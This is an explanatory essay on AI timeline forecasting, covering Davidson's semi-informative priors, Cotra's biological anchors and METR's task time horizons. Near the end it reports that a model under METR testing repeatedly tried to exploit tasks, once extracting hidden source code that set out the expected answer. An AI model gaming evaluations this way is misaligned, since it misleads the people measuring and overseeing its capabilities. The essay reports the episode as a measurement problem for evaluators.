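*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses reference classes to estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded AI as a field, and has heard only how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI does not yet exist. A prior is a probability held before looking at specific evidence. Davidson calls his "semi-informative" because it draws on common sense and past technologies but not on knowledge of how AI works.

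He starts from a puzzle set by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If the sun has risen on each of n days and you know nothing else, how likely is it to rise tomorrow? Laplace's answer, the rule of succession, is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is the same as adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. He applies the rule to AGI by counting each year since 1956 as a failed trial. After 64 failures, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

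Davidson considers this far too high, because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the field's first year and a 91% chance in its first ten. He therefore replaces the initial 50% with a lower first-trial probability, 1/N. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + n). The chance that the next k trials all fail is then

(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + k − 2)/(N + n + k − 1).

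Nearly everything cancels, which leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + k − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives

chance of success within the next k trials = k / (N − 1 + n + k).

From the end of 2020, n is 64 and k is 16. If N is 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or about 4%. Other inputs give these results:

| First-trial probability | Start date | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 1956 | 9% |
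| 1/300 | 1956 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1956 | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 1800 | 3% |
| 1/300 | 2000 | 5% |

The formula assumes one imaginary success, as Laplace's rule does. If it assumed half a success instead, each failure would count double, and the estimate for N = 300 would fall from 4.2% to 3.6%.

Past failure to build AGI lowers the odds surprisingly little. If the annual chance started at 1/300, 64 years without AGI only lower it to 1/364. Decades of failed attempts are therefore not enough to justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1%. Someone who gave that figure would need to have expected from the start that AGI would take many centuries.

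The start date also has a limited effect. A start in 5000 BC gives only 0.2% if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year today. When Davidson weighted each year by the technological progress made in it, the estimate went back up to about 3%.

The distribution has a very long tail. With N = 300 and a start in 1956, the formula doesn't reach even odds until 2383.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

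The result therefore depends mostly on N, for which Davidson used four reference classes. The right-hand column shows the formula's result for each class, with a start in 1956.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious research field is trying to build | above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | above 0.5%; 4%; 12% |
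| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | below 9%, or below 4% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 6% |

Davidson gives most weight to ambitious technologies. His supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists ten scientific and technological achievements that took 78 years on average. They include antibiotics, the periodic table, electrification and the path from the first aeroplanes to the Moon landing. Nuclear power was the quickest, taking 21 years from 1930, when physicists did not yet know of the strong nuclear force, to the first power plant. Steam was the slowest, taking 148 years from the first commercial engine to supplying 80% of power in the United States.

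An average of 78 years suggests a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. Davidson's cautious estimate is lower, at 1/300, mainly because he had left failed projects off the list. He also thought that AGI might be unusually ambitious and might need several separate breakthroughs. An estimate of 1/300 implies a 25% chance of success in the first century of effort, which "feels roughly right" to him. He set the lower limit at 1/3,000 because he thinks nobody should put that chance below about 3%.

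These dates give weak support for any particular number. The timeline for steam ends when it dominates American power, but the one for solar panels ends when they supply 2.6% of the world's electricity. Some items also don't fit the class. For example, nobody in 1895 was trying to build the standard model of particle physics, since physicists had not yet discovered the electron. And the division by three isn't based on any data about failed projects.

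The limit from technologies under development is a check against absurd results. Davidson supposed that researchers in 2020 were pursuing ten transformative technologies and expected fewer than one to arrive every 20 years on average, so he could not give each of the ten a high chance of arriving within a decade. The limit from transformative developments assumes two such events in all of history, which makes it a milestone list with two entries.

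The best data come from mathematics. AI Impacts tracked notable conjectures, which it had not selected for difficulty, and found that an unsolved one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. But Davidson considers this the least informative reference class, because proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI. This problem is common with reference classes, because the cases with good records often don't resemble the event being forecast.

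Davidson's reviewers proposed other reference classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Davidson did not calculate the odds these would give, but he argued that alchemy would need different inputs: an earlier start, fewer people working on it today and a higher chance that the goal is impossible. The human brain shows that general intelligence can exist, while alchemists had no such example of their goal.

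### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in all the research done on AI so far. He assumed that the odds from calendar years would be right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research. AI publications had been growing at about 11% a year, so each calendar year contained roughly two and a half typical years of progress. The 64 years of failure then count as about 160 trials and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40, which gives

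40 / (299 + 160 + 40) = 8%.

He also tried a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone had used to develop a single AI system. That quantity was growing faster still, so this version packs even more trials into the years before 2036. These are his estimates for that date:

| One trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
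| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI is impossible 10%. He then reduced the weight of the versions under which AGI was most likely to have arrived before 2020. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%. He chose the weights by intuition and expected other people using the same framework to get different answers.

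### What the method leaves out

The method ignores what AI systems can do, the opinions of AI researchers, estimates of how much computing power AGI needs and any judgement of how far the field has come. Davidson left these out deliberately, to find a starting point that other evidence could then change. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. AI had improved enormously by then, but the estimate still fell by almost half because the method counts no achievement except AGI itself.

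A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the method, called the result "useless" because they saw no sense in a clear-cut "first trial", let alone in giving it a probability that also determines the odds of every later trial. Davidson answers that trials are only a way to generate a curve, and that dividing years into months makes no difference if the chance of success over the first century stays the same. He thinks any other reasonable curve with the same chance over that century would change the figure for 2036 by less than a factor of two, though he admits his argument is not conclusive.

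One of his tests supports this. If AGI requires two independent tasks instead of one, the 4.2% becomes 5.4%, and with a hundred tasks it becomes 6.9%. The figure rises because he holds the chance of success over the first century fixed, which makes success less likely in the early decades and more likely in later ones. But he assumes nothing about how many tasks remain. If three independent tasks were known to be unsolved after 64 years, even Laplace's very optimistic rule would give only 0.8%. The method excludes evidence about whether several independent obstacles remain.

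Davidson also wanted to test the method on technologies that people in 1920 thought would be important, to see whether its odds would have been about right, but he left this for future work.

### Can anyone predict a discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge and nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, later illustrated the point with the wheel. Anyone predicting its invention would have to explain what a wheel is, and would then have invented it.

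Predicting AGI differs from predicting the wheel because Davidson defines AGI by what it can do, not how it works. People can understand the prediction without knowing how to build the machine, just as mathematicians can bet on when someone will prove a conjecture without having a proof. Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but not estimating the odds of when it will happen. The argument is still a good reason to spread those odds over a wide range of dates, since the timing depends on ideas that nobody can list in advance.

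Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, so one that has held for centuries can end within a decade. This is an objection to Kurzweil, who calls accelerating technological progress a law and extends it back to the beginning of the universe. It is a weaker objection to a forecaster who names the conditions behind a trend, such as money for larger computers, and keeps checking that they hold.

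### Disagreements about history

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society are mostly disagreeing about history and technological change, and much less about the technology itself. Each side has to take a position on three questions that, in their view, science cannot settle:

- whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether we could recognise it;
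- how far ahead, and from how much of the past, anyone can sensibly make predictions about technology;
- whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that hold progress back.

The same history supports very different forecasts. Kurzweil expects successive technologies to keep progress accelerating. Economists who study innovation have found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which suggests that progress will stagnate unless research effort keeps growing. Daron Acemoglu, an economist sceptical of the claims made for AI, limits his forecasts to ten years.

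Fisher and Severini also doubt that surveys avoid the problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's arguments and used surveys of experts instead. But only 31% of the people contacted replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators. Many of them may already have accepted the idea of a singularity, in which case the dates they gave would not be new evidence for it.

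Sarma and colleagues offer some support for this view of the debate, reporting that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. But evidence can settle more than Fisher and Severini allow. If the target is a list of tasks, observers can check whether a machine does them, so it matters little whether the machine has real intelligence. Researchers are also beginning to be able to measure whether innovations outpace bottlenecks, at least within AI. METR's November 2026 estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, though imprecise, is evidence about whether AI speeds up research. Forecasters still have to judge how much of the distant past to use.

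### When forecasts change the outcome

A forecast of AGI, unlike a forecast of an eclipse, may affect when the event happens. This is known as reflexivity. Companies and governments that expect AGI have a strong reason to try to build it first. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

In Davidson's model, investors' confidence could nearly double the odds of AGI by 2036. When he measured trials in computing power and used his central assumptions, the chance was 7% if the largest project spent $100 million on computing and 13% if it spent $100 billion. He thought the larger sum plausible only if earlier systems had convinced investors that returns would be huge.

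Forecasts can also delay what they predict. In 2023 prominent AI researchers signed a statement warning that AI might cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the warning when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. If such measures slow development, people who predicted an early date for transformative AI may turn out wrong partly because governments listened to them.

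Forecasters can deal with some of this by stating the conditions their forecasts assume, as Lifland and his colleagues did. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a timeline would change under different levels of investment or different diplomatic agreements. But these forecasts can be scored only if their conditions come about.

### Who has the burden of proof?

Fisher and Severini place a heavy burden on people who expect a transformation, because those people have to defend a position on all three questions. Karnofsky had a similar reaction at first. He suggests turning the feeling that a claim is "too wild" into a starting probability. For example, almost no start-ups become anything like Google, so a founder who says theirs will be the next Google needs evidence that it is different.

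For AGI, Karnofsky takes Davidson's central estimates as one such starting point: 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. His own figure for transformative AI by 2060 was about 50%. He describes Davidson's probabilities as "not much lower" than his own and concludes that the burden of proof is not enormous. This is a little generous, because moving from 13% to 50% takes evidence that is nearly seven times as likely if AGI arrives by 2060 as if it does not. Someone who starts from Davidson's 4.6% and now sees an even chance by 2036 needs evidence about twenty times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it does not. That is a lot to ask of expert opinion alone, but direct measurements of AI could conceivably provide it.

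A government that refuses to forecast AGI still acts on an estimate of its likelihood. If it makes no preparations before 2040, it is acting as if the chance of needing them were negligible, and others can't easily criticise or correct that estimate because it is unwritten. Where policies would work whenever AGI arrives, governments can sensibly choose them without a forecast. But some preparations are expensive and useful only if AGI comes soon.

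A range can help with those decisions even if it is wide. Suppose a safeguard would completely prevent a certain loss if AGI arrived by 2036, and would otherwise be wasted. It is worth buying if

chance of AGI by 2036 > cost of the safeguard / size of the loss.

With Davidson's range of 1% to 18%, a safeguard is worth buying if it costs less than 1% of the loss and not worth buying if it costs more than 18%. A more precise forecast would matter only for safeguards that cost something in between. However, the calculation can give the wrong answer if the true chance lies outside the range.

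Sarma and colleagues compare this with defence planning, in which officials prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. They suggest that governments also choose observable events that would make them revise their plans, such as an AI completing a several-week software project by itself. A government could then start with modest preparations and expand them when such an event occurs, without settling on a date for AGI.

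## How do computing-power models choose and weight their anchors?

Davidson's priors leave out any estimate of how much computing power advanced AI needs. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) bases its forecast of transformative AI (TAI) on such an estimate. Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could afford to train a single model powerful enough to be transformative. Nobody had trained such a model, so she used the human brain and its evolution to make several estimates, called anchors, of how much computation the training would take.

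### From operations to a date

Cotra's model compares two quantities. One is the number of arithmetic operations it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. The other is the number that the biggest spender could afford, which grows every year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists the three sources of growth in a guide to the model:

- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years or so, and levels off after falling by a factor of a million.
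- Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a ceiling.
- From 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

If algorithms take 2.5 years to halve the requirement, the three trends add up to 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year, and

yearly growth = 2^1.3 ≈ 2.5.

At that rate, a requirement ten times as large delays the date by about two and a half years, or by about four years once spending has reached its ceiling.

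The model's probability that the computing would be affordable was 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She thought the probabilities were too high for the first few years, when a developer might have the computing but lack the data or a reliable system. She thought they were too low for the distant future, because by then researchers would probably have found another route.

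### The six anchors

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-sized network, with feedback every 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-sized network, with feedback every 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
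| Long-horizon network | Brain-sized network, with feedback every 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. In that case, Cotra assumed, transformative AI would not arrive this century. (Epoch AI's guide swaps the weights of the short and long horizons.)

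The lifetime anchor starts from a human brain performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, which adds up to 10²⁴ operations over a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra multiplied this total by 1,000, partly because AI systems need far more experience than people do. For example, GPT-3, a 2020 language model, was trained on the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of reading. She then ruled out amounts of computation that companies had already used without producing transformative AI, which raised the median to 10²⁸ operations.

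For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated that the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 operations per second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, their nervous systems together performed 10²⁵ operations per second. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds or so since the first neurons, the total is 10⁴¹ operations.

The three neural-network anchors assume a model that performs 10¹⁶ operations per second when it works at human speed. Networks of that size, if built like those of 2020, would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Studies of language models suggest that so many parameters need roughly 10¹³ pieces of training data. The calculation is then

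operations = 10¹⁶ × seconds per piece of data × 10¹³.

The number of seconds is the "effective horizon", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It may be a second for predicting the next word and years for learning to do original science. The short-horizon anchor has a median of 32 seconds, which gives 3 × 10³⁰. Cotra's figure is a little higher, probably because she multiplied whole probability distributions rather than just their midpoints.

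The genome anchor also assumes long horizons, but with only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of human DNA. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains, so AI researchers might find something similarly compact. Cotra doubted this. Mice have genomes about as large as ours, so if the anchor were right, a few million dollars should have been enough to build a mouse-sized system that could learn a new video game in minutes, but nobody had done so.

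### Measured inputs and judged inputs

The size of the genome, past chip prices and the computation used to train existing models are all measurements. The figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain is partly measured. Neuroscientists have estimates of the number of synapses and how often they fire, but they can't measure how many computer operations each firing is equivalent to.

Most of the other inputs are judgements. Cotra allowed a factor of ten for artificial networks being less efficient than the brain, and chose the factor of 1,000 for the lifetime anchor "somewhat arbitrarily". She made no such adjustment to the evolution anchor. Engineers could probably improve on evolution, which would lower the estimate, but she might also have undercounted what evolution computed, which would raise it, and she assumed that the two effects cancel out.

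The effective horizon was her largest source of uncertainty. Real work mixes skills that people learn over seconds with skills that take years, and the average depends on how much practice the slow skills need. In one of her calculations, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80%, and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if it is 20%. If computing power grows two and a half times a year, it takes 13 years to grow by that factor.

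Cotra describes her weights as translations of qualitative arguments into rough numbers. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less computing power would be enough, but could see how someone might put it at one in three. At one in three, the median date would come only when computing power reached the level of the evolution anchor or beyond.

### Moving weight from the longest tasks to the shortest

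Suppose a forecaster thinks that skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, and so moves the long-horizon anchor's 15% weight to the short-horizon anchor, which then has 35%. The forecaster can estimate the effect by giving each anchor a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, centred on its median with a standard deviation of four powers of ten.

Half the total probability lies below about 1.6 × 10³⁵ operations with Cotra's weights, and below about 7 × 10³³, 23 times lower, with the new ones. That brings the date forward by three and a half years if all three trends are still continuing, and by about five and a half if spending has reached its ceiling. The median moves from 2052 to about 2047 or 2048. The shift is nearly the same with standard deviations of three or five powers of ten.

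This change is small given how much the views on how AI learns differ. Astral Codex Ten similarly found that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors cancel out.

Changing many inputs at once has a much larger effect. Simon and Vasco, in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, report the range that Cotra considered plausible. Her median date for transformative AI ranged from 2040 under her most aggressive assumptions to 2090 under her most conservative ones, and her probability of it arriving by 2036 ranged from 45% to 2%.

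### Different forecasters, same model

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters predicted some of the quantities that determine when computing becomes affordable. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar replaces Cotra's estimates of those quantities with theirs and keeps her anchors. The chance that the required computing is attainable by 2030 falls from 8% to about 3%, and the chance by 2050 falls from 46% to about 20%. The median date moves nearly three decades later, to about 2080. Because the anchors are unchanged, the whole delay comes from slower expected growth in affordable computing.

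Cotra moved in the other direction. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She gave several reasons, roughly in order of importance:

- She had lowered the bar. In 2020 she imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because faster AI research would soon produce the rest.
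- Such a model might not need to learn new skills efficiently, so short training horizons looked more plausible. She also gave separate weight to simply scaling up language models to about the size of a brain.
- Growing revenue from AI could draw in more research money, and AI could speed up the research itself. Her original trend lines included neither effect.
- Larger models had kept improving, and had done better on some benchmarks than forecasters expected.
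- She had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

Only the last of these corrects a measurement. At the rates above, it accounts for two and a half to four years of the ten-year shift, and most of the rest comes from her new view of what the first transformative system must do. One new measurement, from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, supported a later date because it showed that larger models need more training data than Cotra had assumed.

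Cotra also described opposing pressures on her judgement. People constantly told her that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although most economists and AI researchers would have called them too short. But a big revision might make her earlier view look unreasonable. Readers noticed that her new numbers implied an almost 4% chance of transformative AI per year in the late 2030s and only 1% per year in the 2040s. Cotra argued that the yearly chance should fall somewhat, because spending could not keep rising so fast, but agreed that her figures would shift if she thought about them more.

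### The direct approach

In 2023 Epoch proposed a "direct approach" that starts from scaling laws instead of an estimate of the brain's computing power. Scaling laws describe how a language model's errors in predicting text shrink as its training computation grows. The errors approach a minimum above zero, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The gap between a model's average error and that minimum measures how far the model's text differs statistically from human text.

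A judge who reads a passage and tries to decide whether a human or a model wrote it gets a little evidence from each token, a word or part of a word. If the gap is δ per token, an ideal judge who starts with even odds will on average be 90% sure after ln 9 / δ tokens. Human judges use the evidence less well, so they need a text that is longer by some factor s:

length needed to tell them apart = s × ln 9 / δ.

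A forecaster chooses a length of text, such as that of a scientific paper, and finds the gap at which judges could no longer tell the model's papers from scientists' papers. The scaling law then gives the computation needed to reach that gap. The argument is that a model can do at least some of a scientist's work if it can produce papers that no expert can distinguish from real ones.

The required computation depends heavily on the chosen length of text. In the Chinchilla scaling law, the gap is inversely proportional to computation raised to the power of about 0.15. To pass for human over a text ten times as long, a model needs a gap ten times smaller, which takes about three million times as much computation. The factor for human judges matters just as much, because if people need ten times as much text as was assumed, the required computation is divided by the same three million.

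So a forecaster must still judge how long a text has to be before imitating it would transform the economy, and how observant the readers are. It is also unclear whether imitation is the right test. An AI might do useful research in a style that no one would mistake for a human's, so the estimate may be too high. The estimate may instead be too low, because a finished biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and many of the experiments behind it, and a model might learn to write convincing papers without learning to make discoveries.

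### Do brains constrain the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the biological method altogether in a 2021 essay. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thought they also use computation too differently for the brain's computation to predict when AGI will arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec had compared computers with the brain in 1988 and predicted human-level machines around 2010, but that date had passed without them.

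Yudkowsky also objected to treating new ideas as a steady reduction in the computation a task needs. *Bio Anchors*, an archive page on the dispute, includes his example of the board game Go. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every few years, researchers in 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, DeepMind's program of 2016, with 8 to 16 times its computing power. But in 2006 they were only beginning to learn to train networks with several layers, and more computing power would not have made up for the missing ideas.

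Karnofsky defended the model as a rough limit in his reply to Yudkowsky's essay, and thought most of the essay's objections were aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made. On his blog, Cold Takes, he also makes an argument that depends less on the exact numbers. He argues that if the trends continue, even some of the most extreme requirements, such as the long-horizon and evolution anchors, will probably become affordable this century.

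Cotra had accepted part of Yudkowsky's point in advance when she wrote that the model understated the chances of transformative AI in later decades because researchers might find a different path. She did not accept that progress would depend on finding some deep core of intelligence. She expected AI to automate more and more of AI researchers' work, perhaps quickly but without a sudden jump.

Karnofsky's defence works better if the model estimates the latest plausible date for AGI than if it estimates the median date. Yudkowsky expected AGI before 2050, which is compatible with 2050 as a latest plausible date. His objection matters when people treat 2050 as the most likely time, as Cotra did when she adopted the model's median as her own. Even the latest plausible date could be too early, because evolution needed an environment for its animals, and simulating a sufficiently rich one might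 take more computation than simulating their brains. Cotra thought this unlikely but was not confident.

### What happened to the inputs

By 2026 forecasters could compare several of the model's inputs with what had actually happened. Astral Codex Ten did so using data from Epoch and John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's later version of the model. Cotra had been roughly right about spending and the price of computing, and so had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. But she had badly underestimated progress in algorithms, expecting them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year when the actual figure was about 3.

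She had warned that she had studied this input least. Her main source was a paper that compared six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year. She reduced that to 1.3 because researchers had been working directly on that benchmark, and she expected slower progress on a broader goal. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about a third of the error, and the original measurement accounts for the rest. The image-recognition task had become easy, and later research found that algorithms improve much more slowly on easy tasks than on hard ones.

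Cotra and Davidson expected effective computing, which combines more computation with better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Correcting only the figure for algorithms would have raised the forecast to about 8.3-fold a year. The 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 calculated above, presumably because Cotra expected spending to surge before 2025.

The simple calculation in the table shows how much this matters. It starts from GPT-3's roughly 10²³ operations in mid-2020 and gives the year in which effective computing reaches each anchor's median at the two growth rates, assuming no ceilings.

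| Anchor | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2038 |

Changing the growth rate moves the medium-horizon date by ten years, twice as far as the reweighting did. Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important, because it shrinks the gap between the short-horizon and long-horizon dates from 13 years to 7. Crox got a similar answer from Davidson's fuller version of the model, which includes AI's own contribution to research. Its median was originally 2043, and with Epoch's numbers it is 2030.

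The right-hand dates depend on growth that may not last. Part of that growth comes from rising spending, and no company can keep multiplying its budget until the late 2030s. The dates for the two largest anchors are therefore probably too early, unless AI speeds up research enough to compensate.

Some critics had identified the weak points before the results came in. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model could depend on one or two inputs, such as the thinly researched figure for algorithmic progress. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and his own version of the model had a median date of 2036. He also thought Cotra's model understated the uncertainty because it used single values for uncertain trends.

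The record is weaker evidence about which anchor is right. Effective computing has passed the lifetime anchor's median without transforming the economy, which counts against that anchor, but Cotra had given it only 5% of the weight. Astral Codex Ten also considers the shortest horizons ruled out, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But Cotra's horizon is the length of experience a model needs in training, which can be much shorter than the tasks it later performs. A model trained mostly to predict the next word may still learn to complete a day's work, and if so, the short-horizon anchor remains possible.

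Astral Codex Ten gives both Cotra and Yudkowsky some credit in their dispute. The new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared, and progress has been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky also argued that AGI would come before 2050 if existing methods succeeded sooner than she expected or researchers found better ones, and the first now looks likely.

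## What must still be chosen when AI capability itself is measured?

Computing-power models rely on a guess about how much computation advanced AI will need. Forecasters can avoid that guess by testing what AI systems can already do, plotting the results over several years and extending the trend. The best-known measure for this is METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

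### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each task has clear instructions and can be scored automatically. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent, a model with tools for working on a computer, then attempts each task six times.

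For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that links a task's length to the chance of success. If t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon, the curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^k],

where k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, which makes k about 0.8. On a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, GPT-5 would then have a 36% chance. Its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

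A 50% horizon is an average, and an AI's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Task length is the time people need, which serves as a measure of difficulty. AI agents usually work several times faster. The people METR timed had never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new hire than for an employee who knows the code.

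### Why the latest models are hard to measure

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. The rise from one hour to 27 implies a slightly slower doubling time of 4.2 months, although the tasks had changed in between.

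The older tasks had become too easy. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less. A revised set had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit. By May, METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update needed longer tasks.

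Testers must also decide how to score runs in which a model cheats. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured horizon depended heavily on how the testers detected and treated the model's attempts to exploit the test. The model made such attempts more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same basic tools. On one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success overstates the model's ability, but counting it as a failure may understate it, because the model might have solved the task without cheating.

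Some important skills are also hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests that depend on judgement. In one, METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the 27-hour figure covers only work with checkable answers.

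### Does the trend depend on the tasks?

In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and retested 14 models (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), which allows a direct test of how the choice of tasks affects the results. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because older models scored lower and newer ones higher, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, which can easily happen without a strict rule for selecting them.

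Growth from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, would take 34 months at the old rate and 27 months at the new one. Most of the seven-month difference between these forecasts comes from the choice of tasks.

Uncertainty in the human times affects METR's horizons more than their trend. METR treats these times as exact, although some rest on one or two attempts and others are guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could change by a factor of 2.3 if METR's timings were consistently too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. Such an error multiplies every task's length by the same number, so it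 raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

A forecaster who extends the line also assumes that every doubling of task length is about equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found instead that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI barely rises as they lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

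In METR's revised figures, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025. Some of the growth in those years therefore probably came from crossing a range where difficulty rises slowly with task length. That can't explain the rapid growth since then, because the tasks were in a range where difficulty rises faster. But the result provides little evidence about the months-long tasks that forecasters need to know about.

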